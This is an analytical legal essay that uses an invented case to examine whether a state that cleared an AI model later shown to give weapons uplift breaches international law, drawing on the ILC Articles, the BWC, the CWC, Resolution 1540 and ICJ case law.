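# State responsibility when an AI model cleared as safe is later found to help people make weapons

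## What makes a state responsible under international law?

State responsibility is the legal position of a state that has breached its international obligations, whether by acting or by failing to act. The rules are general, so they would apply to a state that let a dangerous AI model reach the public just as they apply to one that leaves mines in its waters or breaks a trade agreement. The AI case now matters in practice because governments test advanced models before release, partly to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. These tests can miss things. If a model passes and is later found to give that help, another state may well ask whether the government that cleared it has broken international law.

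*Weapons uplift* is the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI model, compared with working without the model. A model that only repeats information available in a library therefore gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Clearance* is a finding by or for a state that a developer may release a model because tests showed no unacceptable uplift.

Current practice falls just short of clearance. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The announcement describes testing, research and "voluntary product improvements", none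 of which amounts to a power to permit or refuse a release. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted reports from the day before NIST's announcement that the Trump administration was considering a stronger measure, the pre-clearance of new models.

### State A and Model M

An invented case makes the rules easier to follow.

- **1 March.** State A's testing institute clears Model M.
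- **1 April.** The developer, a private company in A, releases M as a hosted service. M runs on computers that the company controls, and users reach it over the internet.
- **1 September.** An outside laboratory shows that M gives serious weapons uplift.
- **November.** An attacker who used M strikes State B.
- **1 December.** State A restricts the use of M.

B will want to hold A responsible. No treaty in force appears to expressly forbid AI weapons assistance, so B would have to rely on older and more general obligations. The general law of responsibility would work the same way if A had accepted a *weapons-assistance prohibition*, meaning a rule that forbids states to give weapons uplift through AI or to let others give it.

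### Two conditions, and what they leave out

The standard statement of the law of state responsibility is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), known as the ILC Articles after the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that wrote them. They are not a treaty. The General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 without deciding their future, as Bodansky and Crook recount in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, and states still disagree about whether to turn them into a convention. The Assembly's legal committee debated the Articles in late 2025. According to the United Nations' summary of that debate, *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, some delegations feared that a negotiation would upset the balance of the text. Some also held that the Articles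 largely reflect customary international law, which binds states through their general practice and their acceptance of it as law. The committee will return to the matter in 2028.

B therefore cannot sue under the Articles themselves and has to argue that the particular article it needs states a rule of customary international law. This is fairly easy for the most basic articles. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has already described as customary the rule that a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs.

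Under Article 2, a state is responsible when an act or omission is *attributable* to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The obligation must be in force at the time of the conduct. If State A accepted a prohibition on weapons assistance only in June, its clearance of the model on 1 March could not breach that prohibition, but its acts or omissions in September could.

A state can be responsible for failing to act just as it can for acting. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that mines lay in its waters and did nothing to warn other states. The International Law Commission observed that claims based on omissions are at least as common as claims based on actions.

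Lawyers separate *primary rules*, which set out what a state must or must not do (it must protect foreign embassies, for example), from *secondary rules*, which determine when a state is responsible for breaking a primary rule and what it then owes. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the Commission's project its structure, insisted on keeping the two apart, and the Articles deal only with secondary rules. B therefore cannot rely on the Articles alone and must first identify an obligation that A has broken.

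The division also explains why Article 2 omits damage and fault, two conditions that many people expect to find there. Each matters only if the primary rule makes it relevant.

Whether a breach requires damage depends on the obligation. The Commission gives the example of a treaty under which states promise to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach at once, and no one has to show a loss. A strict prohibition on weapons assistance might work the same way, so A could be in breach in April, before anyone was hurt, and the November attack would mainly affect what A owes. If A's obligation were instead to prevent a particular kind of harm to other states, there might be no breach before the attack. The ICJ took a related view of causation in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a summary by the law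 firm HSF Kramer, a claimant need not prove causation to establish responsibility but must prove it to obtain reparation.

Fault works in much the same way. The general law does not require an intention to harm, but a particular obligation may depend on what officials knew or whether they were negligent. The Articles contain no presumption either way. Whether good faith helps A therefore depends on the obligation, and above all on whether it requires an effort or an outcome.

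Complying with its own law, by contrast, does not excuse A, whatever the obligation. Under Article 3, the clearance could still be internationally wrongful even if A's statute required the institute to clear any model that passed a fixed set of tests, and M passed them. In 1923, Germany argued that its neutrality orders justified keeping the steamship *Wimbledon* out of the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that the orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. A's paperwork may still be useful evidence of what its testers checked.

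These rules are not specific to AI. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) argues that military AI raises no unique issues under the law of state responsibility, and that the difficulties come from gaps in the primary rules. Its example is an army that fires on civilians by mistake, where it is clear which state the army belongs to. With Model M, a private company and a private attacker stand between State A and the harm, so attribution is harder to establish.

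### Whose act was it?

A state can act only through people or groups, and the rules of attribution decide whose acts and omissions count as the state's. As a general rule, only organs of government, and those who act under their direction, instigation or control, act for the state. International law could in theory charge a state with everything its citizens and companies do, but the rules are narrower, partly to limit responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of private people.

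Attribution is easiest for State A's testing institute. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state, whatever the organ's function and however junior the official. A body placed like CAISI, inside a government department, plainly qualifies. Giving the institute a separate legal personality would not help A, because a state cannot escape responsibility by dividing itself into units under its own law. Calling the clearance advisory would not help either. The International Law Commission noted that even "guidance" to the private sector is clearly attributable, though whether the guidance breaches an obligation is a separate question. If an evaluator skipped tests that the institute's protocol required, the resulting clearance would still be A's act under Article 7, because an official who exceeds authority or disobeys instructions while acting in an official capacity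 still acts for the state.

Suppose a private evaluation company tested M. Article 5 attributes to the state the conduct of a body that is not an organ but that the state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority", so long as the body is acting in that capacity. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is the state's conduct but whose ticket sales are not. If A's statute makes the evaluator's certificate a legal condition of release, issuing the certificate is probably the state's conduct too. If the developer simply hired the evaluator, the report is private work. For arrangements in between, the Commission looked to the content of the powers, how the state conferred them, their purpose, and how far the body must account to government for their use. Even if the report is private, a ministry that relies on it to clear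 M has itself acted, and Article 4 attributes that act to the state.

The developer is a private actor, and private conduct is not in itself conduct of the state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions, direction or control must relate to the specific conduct complained of, which here is putting M on the market and keeping it there.

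Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, the rebels it funded in Nicaragua, but refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States without proof of "effective control" over the operations concerned. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case, although the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different issue, namely which humanitarian rules applied to the conflict. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* favours the looser test for armed groups that use AI, because proving that a state directed a particular violation is so hard.

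The choice between the two tests of control hardly matters for Model M, because even overall control involves a share in planning and supervising the operations. A regulator that tests a product and then allows its release does not have that role. The release could be attributed to A if A had ordered it, or had used its ownership of the developer to bring it about, though ownership alone would not be enough. The attacker's link to A is weaker still, unless A's officials were involved in the attack.

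### Approving a release does not make it the state's own

B has a reply to this. A *approved* the release, it may say, and by approving it made it A's own.

The Tehran hostages case lends the reply some support. Militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979, and the ICJ did not treat the initial seizure as an act of Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini and other organs of the state then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, which the Court held made it an act of the Iranian state. Article 11 states the general rule that private conduct becomes the state's if and to the extent that the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own.

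But the International Law Commission set that threshold well above ordinary approval. States often endorse things in a general sense without assuming responsibility for them. Article 11 applies only if the state identifies the conduct and clearly and unequivocally makes it its own. A clearance does not do this, because it is a judgement about test results and leaves the developer to decide whether and when to release M. Similarly, under the commentary on Article 5, a law that merely permits an activity as part of general regulation does not give public authority to those who carry it on. If it did, a state would be responsible for the conduct of every airline and drug company its regulators had licensed. A could meet the Article 11 threshold by, for example, presenting M as a national service and accepting responsibility for its release, but on the facts given it has not.

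B's better argument is about A's own conduct. Even before Khomeini's decree, when the militants' conduct was not attributable to Iran, Iran was responsible for failing to take appropriate steps to protect the embassy. The 2025 climate opinion applies the same reasoning to regulation. HSF Kramer quotes the Court's remark that a state may be responsible where it has not taken the necessary measures to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. B would therefore complain that A cleared a model it should not have cleared, or that A failed to prevent what others did with it. Either complaint needs a primary rule. Iran had a duty to protect the embassy, and B must find a comparable duty that covers M.

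### Three moments at which a breach might lie

The clearance of 1 March is a positive act of A's own institute, so it is easily attributed to A, and A's responsibility depends on whether an obligation forbade the clearance or required better testing. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state can incur responsibility at the development or procurement stage, before anyone deploys a system, and considers many of the arguments relevant beyond the military. The parallel is partial because A neither built nor bought M, but it suggests that the clearance could have been a breach in March even though M had harmed nobody by then.

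From 1 April, A's relevant conduct is an omission, namely leaving M available. Until September, nobody has shown A that anything is wrong. If A has a duty to ensure that no model gives uplift, its ignorance might not matter, and it would be in breach from the first day of release. If its duty is to take reasonable care, it may have done nothing wrong in these five months, unless it should have kept testing.

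A took 91 days to restrict M after the laboratory's result of 1 September, and the attack happened during that time. B's case is probably strongest here, because A can no longer say that the danger was unknown. B would still have to show when the result reached A's officials and what they could have done about it. Besides restricting M, A may have had a duty to warn other states, as Albania's wrong in the Corfu Channel was its failure to give a warning.

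A breach can also combine an act on one of these dates with an omission on the other. The International Law Commission gave the example of a neutral state that lays mines off its coast and fails to give other states the notice that a 1907 Hague convention requires, where responsibility rests on the act and the omission together. A defensible clearance in March and silence in September could likewise form a single breach, if B can find an obligation that covers the two together.

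## Which rules could a state break by letting such a model circulate?

The rules State B can invoke depend first on how it was attacked. If the attacker spread a disease, B can invoke the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, and if the weapon was a nerve agent, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, covers biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. None of these covers an attack on B's power grid or a bomb made from ordinary explosives, so in those cases B would have to rely mostly on customary law. None of these rules mentions AI, so B has to show that rules written for laboratories, factories and smugglers also cover Model M.

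### If the weapon was biological

Under Article I of the BWC, a party may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to use them. M is a general-purpose product built by a private company and is none of these things, and A itself acquired nothing. Article I matters to B mainly because Articles III and IV refer back to its list.

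Article III helps B less than it first appears to. It bans parties from transferring the listed items "to any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on helping others make or acquire them covers only help to "any State, group of States or international organizations", which leaves out lone attackers and terrorist groups. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 likewise bans transfers to anyone but assistance only to certain states. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*, describes Article III as a ban on assisting "anyone", and B would have a much better case if the treaty were worded that way.

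B could argue instead that A allowed a transfer. A 2011 committee paper of the BWC Seventh Review Conference describes Article III as covering recipients at "international, national or sub-national levels", so a private attacker can be a recipient. But Article III concerns the transfer of agents, toxins, weapons or equipment, and M passes on know-how.

The parties' later statements support B a little on this point. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) recalls that several review conferences told states not to use Article III to restrict peaceful transfers of "scientific knowledge, technology, equipment and materials". That warning would be odd if Article III could never apply to knowledge. Such statements can carry legal weight because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties about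 what a treaty means. But the inference is weak, because the delegations were protecting peaceful trade and had no evident wish to widen the ban.

Article IV is the provision most favorable to B. It requires each party to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production or acquisition of the listed items on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This duty plainly covers what private people do.

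One difficulty for B is that if the attacker grew the pathogen in a third country, the production did not happen under A's jurisdiction. B might reply that developing a weapon includes designing it, and that part of the development took place in A because M did some of the design work on servers there. This argument fits the rule's wording, though no court appears to have ruled on it. It is much stronger for a model that designed the agent than for one that explained a difficult step.

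The other difficulty is that M is a general-purpose tool, as is most of what anyone would use to make a biological weapon. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that earlier control efforts considered restricting breweries, since brewing equipment can also produce weapons. It would be absurd to say that every state with an unlicensed brewery breaches Article IV. But "any necessary measures" contains no exemption for general-purpose tools, and the measure needed here may be narrow. A could leave M on the market and require only that it stop helping people with pathogens.

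A sensible reading lies between these two. Article IV covers M to the extent that M makes a real difference to someone's ability to produce a listed agent, which is what weapons uplift measures. On this reading, the clearance of 1 March was one of A's preventive measures, and B's complaint is that it was inadequate. What A had to achieve then depends on whether "prevent" requires a state to make an effort or to secure the outcome.

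### If the weapon was chemical, and what "assist" means

The CWC's ban on assistance is wider than the BWC's in the way B needs. Under Article I(1)(d), a party undertakes never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty forbids to states. "Anyone" includes the private attacker, and "in any way" has no obvious exception for information or software. A chemist who knowingly sends a terrorist the missing part of a production method has assisted the terrorist, and it is hard to see why the same help should be treated differently when it comes from a computer program.

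But Article I(1)(d) binds A, and A itself did not send anyone a method. The developer's conduct is not attributable to A, so B has to argue that A assisted the attacker by clearing the model. The article does not specify whether A must have known, or even intended, that this would happen. B will argue that this omission, together with the opening words "never under any circumstances", makes A's state of mind irrelevant.

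The CWC's ban on assisting forbidden activities probably does not cover accidental help, because "assist" appears beside "encourage" and "induce", which are difficult to do by accident. The same phrase appears in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and some governments have read it narrowly there. Australia declared that it would take "assist" to mean "actual and direct physical participation" in a forbidden activity. The United Kingdom declared that merely taking part in operations with the forces of a state outside the treaty would not by itself be assistance. These declarations concern a different treaty and come from governments with a military alliance to protect, so they do not settle the meaning of the CWC. However, in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the ICJ held that complicity in genocide, a related concept, requires a positive act of support given with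 full knowledge of the facts.

If something like that test applies to "assist", neither of the important dates helps B's case. A acted in March, when it did not know that M gave uplift. By September it may have known, but it only failed to act. Even if it did know, it knew only that somebody could misuse M, not that this attacker was doing so. The provision would fit far better if A's officials had read the laboratory's result, learned that a particular group was using M, and renewed the clearance anyway.

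If the rule were read as requiring no mental element, A would be in breach in March. A state would also seem to be in breach whenever it licensed a chemical plant and a thief later stole precursor chemicals from it. I doubt that many governments believe they accepted such a broad obligation.

Article VII(1)(a) requires A to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids a state to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. Since the treaty forbids states to assist "anyone", A must outlaw private assistance as well. On its national implementation page, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's implementing body, describes this as a duty to adopt the "necessary measures" within each state's legal structures.

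B can therefore ask whether A's law makes it an offence for a company to knowingly keep online a model that helps people make chemical weapons. If it doesn't, A may be in breach of Article VII, however well its institute tested M. If it does, and A enforces the law, A has largely done what paragraph 1(a) requires. The BWC requires more, since its parties must "prohibit and prevent".

### Resolution 1540

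B can rely on Resolution 1540 without showing that A signed anything, because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and its operative paragraphs bind every UN member. The Council also had private actors in mind when it adopted the resolution.

Under paragraph 1, states must refrain from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The phrase is broad enough to cover information. But the support must come from A and go to people making such an attempt, so B faces the same difficulty as with "assist".

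Paragraph 2, which resembles Article VII of the CWC, requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against private weapons-making and against assisting it. A general criminal statute would probably cover the attacker. Whether it would also cover a developer that ignored the September result depends on how A's courts treat knowledge and complicity.

Paragraph 3 is the most relevant to the clearance, because it requires "effective measures to establish domestic controls" against proliferation, including controls over "related materials". A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by relevant treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists and could be used to design, make or use the weapons. M might well be technology, but it counts as a related material only if one of those instruments covers it, and A writes its own national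 list.

B can fairly reply that the word "including" introduces only one kind of control the duty covers, so A still needed effective domestic controls even if M was on nobody's list. A will point to its testing institute. Because A tested M, even though it wrongly cleared it, A is in a better position than a state that had never examined any model.

### Harm that begins on a state's territory

Customary law has the advantage of applying regardless of the type of weapon. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ based its finding against Albania on every state's general duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

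This rule covers only what a state knowingly allows, so it fits the spring poorly and the autumn better. Its territorial requirement is hard to apply in both periods. In the Corfu Channel case, the mines lay in Albanian waters. Here, the attacker who used M may never have entered A, and if M's servers are there, only an exchange of questions and answers took place on A's territory. B would have to persuade a court that supplying the means of an attack from A's territory counts as using that territory for the attack.

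A related duty, to prevent harm across borders, grew out of pollution cases. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged land in the American state of Washington. The International Law Commission later drafted articles on preventing such harm, but confined them to activities that cause it through their "physical consequences". M differs substantially from a smelter because its answers do no damage until a person decides to act on them.

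Neil McDonald argues in *The Role of Due Diligence in International Law* (2019) that states have no general duty to take care that nothing under their control injures others. On his account, due diligence is a standard of care that binds a state only where a particular primary rule calls for it. If he is right, B could not derive a duty to be careful with AI from the cases on embassies, minefields and smelters.

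In *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), which deals with harmful computer operations, Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias regard the debate over a general principle as a distraction. They argue that, whatever the label, states already owe a patchwork of protective duties, including the Corfu Channel duty, the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm, and duties under human rights law and the law of armed conflict. These duties apply to new technologies by default, without a special rule for each.

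The disagreement has limited importance for B, because either way B has to name a particular duty and show that it covers A's conduct. How easily an old duty extends to a new activity remains in dispute, and governments have been cautious about this. In 2015 a UN group of government experts placed a version of the Corfu Channel duty among its voluntary norms for cyberspace, and the United Kingdom later took the view that state practice had not yet established a specific customary rule of due diligence there. Coco and Dias have the stronger argument about defaults, because international law normally continues to apply when a new technology appears. But it is still hard to say whether the Corfu Channel duty, on its own terms, covers a state that leaves a dangerous model within an attacker's reach. It arguably does for the period after 1 September, but very probably does not for the clearance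 in March.

### Do precaution and the right to life already require regulation?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, offer a more ambitious route. They argue that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, even though no treaty says so. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts believe that AI might cause human extinction. They do not agree on the probability, but they generally accept that it is above zero.
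2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures where the harm could be serious and irreversible.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and so extends beyond the environmental treaties in which it is most familiar.
4. Human rights law obliges states to protect life. Read together with the precautionary principle, this obliges them to act against the risk from AI before anyone can prove how large it is.

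The argument depends heavily on its third step, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the exact legal contours of the precautionary principle remain debated. International courts have been cautious about it. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting a river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but held that it did not reverse the burden of proof. A year later, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law, but that trend was in environmental law and is some way short of a general principle that governs software.

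The fourth step has support from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In its General Comment 36 of 2018, on the right to life, the Committee took the view that states must take appropriate measures to ensure that companies on their territory respect the right to life of people abroad, where the effect on those people is direct and reasonably foreseeable. B's complaint is close to this situation. However, the Committee's comments do not bind states, and the United States, for one, has long disputed that the Covenant protects people outside a state's territory. A would also argue that the effect was not direct, since it depended on the attacker's decision.

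Even if all four steps succeed, B would be applying Druzin and colleagues' argument about extinction to a smaller danger, M's uplift. This weakens the appeal to irreversible catastrophe on which the case for precaution rests. However, the danger has been measured by September, which helps B because it then hardly needs a principle about uncertainty.

The bigger problem is that A did regulate. A duty to regulate AI is a good argument against a government that lets developers release whatever they like, but it does not require every clearance to be correct. B would also have to argue that precaution governs the testing, so that a test that fails to find uplift is not enough for release while serious doubt remains. That is a reasonable thing to ask of a regulator, but a duty to regulate does not by itself establish that the law requires that much care.

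### Prohibitions that states have yet to accept

A weapons-assistance prohibition written for AI would spare B most of this. Several groups have proposed something of the kind.

Scientists at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing issued a consensus statement with a red line against AI systems that substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the rule B would like, but the signatories were individuals, so the statement binds no government.

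The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, has much wider backing, with more than 300 prominent signatories and over 90 organisations. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. No such agreement appears to be in place, with only weeks of the year left. The organisers deliberately endorse no specific prohibitions and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

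Whether B had a case would depend on those definitions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* distinguishes limits on how people use AI from limits on what AI systems can do. A ban on using AI to build weapons would apply to the attacker, and A could comply by making such use a crime. If the rule instead banned releasing models that can help people build weapons, it would cover M itself, and therefore the clearance.

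The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in May 2024, contains neither ban. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Under Article 16, parties are to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a party could make that assessment in good faith without banning anything.

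Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, thinks calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". He argues that governments would first need to share a perception of the threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they must do something about it, and he sees neither condition being met. In his view, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. He also thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin, because every additional participant makes a deal harder.

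Lewis also doubts that AI changes the danger as much as people fear. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use, and that AI does not remove those obstacles. As evidence, he says nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. He omits the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. The history is less reassuring than he suggests, though he may still be right that these weapons are hard to use.

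The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answers the political argument by presenting red lines as the lowest common denominator, on which even rival governments can agree because none of them wants a disaster that crosses borders. The BWC is some evidence for this, since Cold War enemies concluded it, but it also supports Lewis, because they did so without any formal system of verification. Governments that all want to avoid disaster may still disagree about where to draw the line or doubt that others will respect it. Lewis is more convincing about the difficulty of a global agreement than about the value of a smaller one. He says that an agreement without China would be of limited value, and he may be right about world security. But B needs only a rule that binds A, and a treaty between a few states would provide one.

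### Where the biological weapons talks stand

Lewis would rather ask what needs to be added to existing agreements such as the BWC. The BWC's parties have been negotiating this since 2023 in a working group that covers compliance, verification and new technology. One paragraph of the group's October 2025 draft applies directly to Model M. It recommends that states develop national measures to "prohibit and prevent" the deliberate misuse of biology that new technologies make possible. The paragraph does not mention AI, uses the word "should", and allows for national circumstances.

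The negotiators have since revised that draft several times. At the August 2026 session the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports of AI-designed viruses as a reason to finish the work, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group decides by consensus, so any party can block the result. Iran and Russia had objected in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

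CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally, by the end of that session. However, the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. One of the hardest remaining subjects was the control of transfers, which also matters for reading Article III. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise and states that want to keep their power to refuse that access.

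The working group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session* gives 11 December as its last day. In a video message on the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and warned that technology was outpacing institutions, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported. If they reach consensus, the report goes to the next review conference in 2027; otherwise the effort may move to another forum. Some delegates were already considering that in August, CBW Events noted, and Richard Guthrie, who writes its reports, thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol would be of little use to B, because it bans the use of biological weapons and A has used none.

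Adoption in 2027 would still not prohibit AI assistance with making weapons. But it could strengthen B's reading of Article IV if the parties agreed that "prohibit and prevent" extends to misuse made possible by new technology. B would argue that this clarified what Article IV had always meant and therefore applied to the clearance of 1 March, while A would argue that it created a new duty that did not exist when the model was cleared.

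## Must the state prevent the outcome, or only take care?

If somebody makes a biological weapon with Model M's help, whether State A has broken Article IV of the BWC depends on what kind of duty "prevent" creates. Under an *obligation of result*, A is in breach if the required outcome does not come about, however hard it tried. Under an *obligation of conduct*, A must make the required effort, and can comply even if the harm occurs. Courts usually judge the effort by *due diligence*, the care they can reasonably expect of a state in A's position.

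### A distinction borrowed from French contract law

René Demogue, a French scholar of private law, proposed the distinction early in the twentieth century. *The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, explains that his *obligation de résultat* guarantees a specific result, while his *obligation de moyens* requires care in performing a contract. French courts later held that a carrier must get its passengers to their destination safely, while a doctor must treat patients carefully but need not cure them. Much of the practical difference was in what the injured person had to prove. A passenger had only to show the injury, and the carrier then had to point to a cause outside its control, whereas a patient had to prove that the doctor was careless.

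Roberto Ago brought this vocabulary into the International Law Commission's drafts in the 1970s. For him, an obligation of conduct prescribed a particular act, such as passing a specified law, while an obligation of result set a goal and let the state choose how to reach it. This made obligations of conduct stricter, because any departure from the prescribed act was an immediate breach, whereas a state that first missed a required result could sometimes still achieve it later. In French law, the duty of result is stricter. Ago's classification therefore kept the civil-law names but largely reversed their sense, and Dupuy (1999) criticised it in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*.

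The International Law Commission eventually dropped the classification from its articles. James Crawford, who led the project in its last years, recommended deleting the draft articles built on it, and the 2001 text defines neither kind of obligation. The Commission kept the distinction only in its commentary on Article 12, where it notes that the distinction may help establish when a breach occurred but has no specific consequences of its own.

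Its example is the case of Mr Colozza, whom an Italian court tried in his absence and sentenced to six years in prison, although he had no actual notice of the trial. The European Court of Human Rights held that Italy owed him a result, the chance of a fair hearing. It found that he had not had that chance, but it also examined what more Italy could have done to make his right effective. So a court may consider the state's efforts even under a duty of result.

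### What the Court required of Serbia

Courts have since returned to something close to the French meaning, and the leading case is about genocide. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosnia's case against Serbia rested on the Genocide Convention of 1948, whose parties undertake to prevent genocide as well as punish it. The International Court of Justice held in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007) that Serbia had neither committed the genocide nor been complicit in it, but was responsible for failing to prevent it.

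The Court classed prevention as an obligation of conduct. A state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but it is not required to succeed. How much it must do depends largely on how much it can influence the people involved. Serbia had exceptional influence over the Bosnian Serbs, whom it had armed and paid, and it could not show that it had done anything to stop the massacre.

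State A has no comparable influence over the attacker, who has no ties to it, but it does have influence over the developer, whose computers run M. If State A's law lets it order a suspension, one order could end everyone's access to M. Few governments that fail to prevent a crime by a private person have had such a simple measure available.

A will almost certainly argue that the attacker would have used another model if M had been unavailable. The International Court of Justice has also rejected this kind of argument. A state that made no effort cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might succeed where one would not. The argument can still matter when the victim seeks financial compensation. The Court refused Bosnia compensation for the failure to prevent genocide because nobody had shown that Serbian efforts would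 have averted it.

The duty to act arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, even if genocide is not certain. By analogy, if the laboratory's result reached A's officials on 1 September, A's duty to do something about M arose that day at the latest, and earlier if they should already have seen the danger. The analogy is imperfect because Serbia knew who threatened whom, and where, while A knew in September only that M could help somebody, somewhere, to build a weapon. B would reply that this difference matters less when the state can remove the means without identifying the criminal.

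The 2007 judgment also helps A by limiting responsibility to cases where a state *manifestly* failed to take measures within its power that might have helped prevent genocide. Forlati notes this limit in *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, and adds that the Court refrained from working out in detail what prevention requires. If an institute ran sensible tests and missed something, that is far from a manifest failure, but three months of inaction after a clear warning is much closer to one.

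Although prevention is a duty of conduct, the Court held that a state breaches it only if genocide takes place. If the Bosnian Serb forces had not committed genocide in July 1995, Serbia would not have been responsible for the same inaction. The Court took this rule from Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, under which a breach of a duty to prevent an event begins when the event occurs.

The drafting history helps explain the oddity. Ago's scheme treated a duty to prevent an event as a duty of result, so no breach could exist until the event happened. The Commission later abandoned the scheme but kept a timing rule that had developed alongside it. In 2007 the Court applied that rule to a duty it had just classed as one of conduct. Longobardo (2019), in *L'obbligo di prevenzione del genocidio e la distinzione fra obblighi di condotta e obblighi di risultato*, observes that legal writers had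 paid little attention to what this classification implies for whether a wrongful act exists.

The Court's reasoning does not automatically apply to the BWC. The Court warned that it was not defining every treaty duty to prevent, since the content of each duty depends on the treaty's wording and the acts it covers. But the Commission's commentary describes duties of prevention as usually requiring best efforts, without a guarantee that the event will not occur. Article IV of the BWC probably contains both a duty to achieve a result and a duty to make an effort. The duty to "prohibit" requires a result, because A either has a law against private biological weapons or does not. Since the duty to "prevent" most likely requires effort, the attack on B does not by itself prove that A broke Article IV.

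### How demanding a duty of effort can be

A duty of effort can be demanding. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice repeated the formula from the Bosnia case and applied it to the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. The Court described the standard of care for the climate as "stringent" and called for a heightened degree of vigilance. Under this standard, a state must not only pass suitable laws but also monitor and enforce them.

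The opinion is not binding, and because it concerns greenhouse gases, B could use it only by analogy. Its most useful point for B is that the required care rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm. Few harms are more serious than an epidemic started on purpose. But the Court called the climate standard stringent because decades of science had established the danger beyond dispute, and on 1 March A had no such evidence about M. The laboratory's result in September made the danger much clearer, so A would then have had to take more care.

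At several points the Court wrote that a state must use "all the means at its disposal". Taken literally, this would make the duty of effort almost a duty of result, because a government that can regulate AI could always prevent the outcome by banning all models. The Court avoided that consequence by tying due diligence to what is reasonable in the state's circumstances. A would rely heavily on that qualification, while B would stress the word "all".

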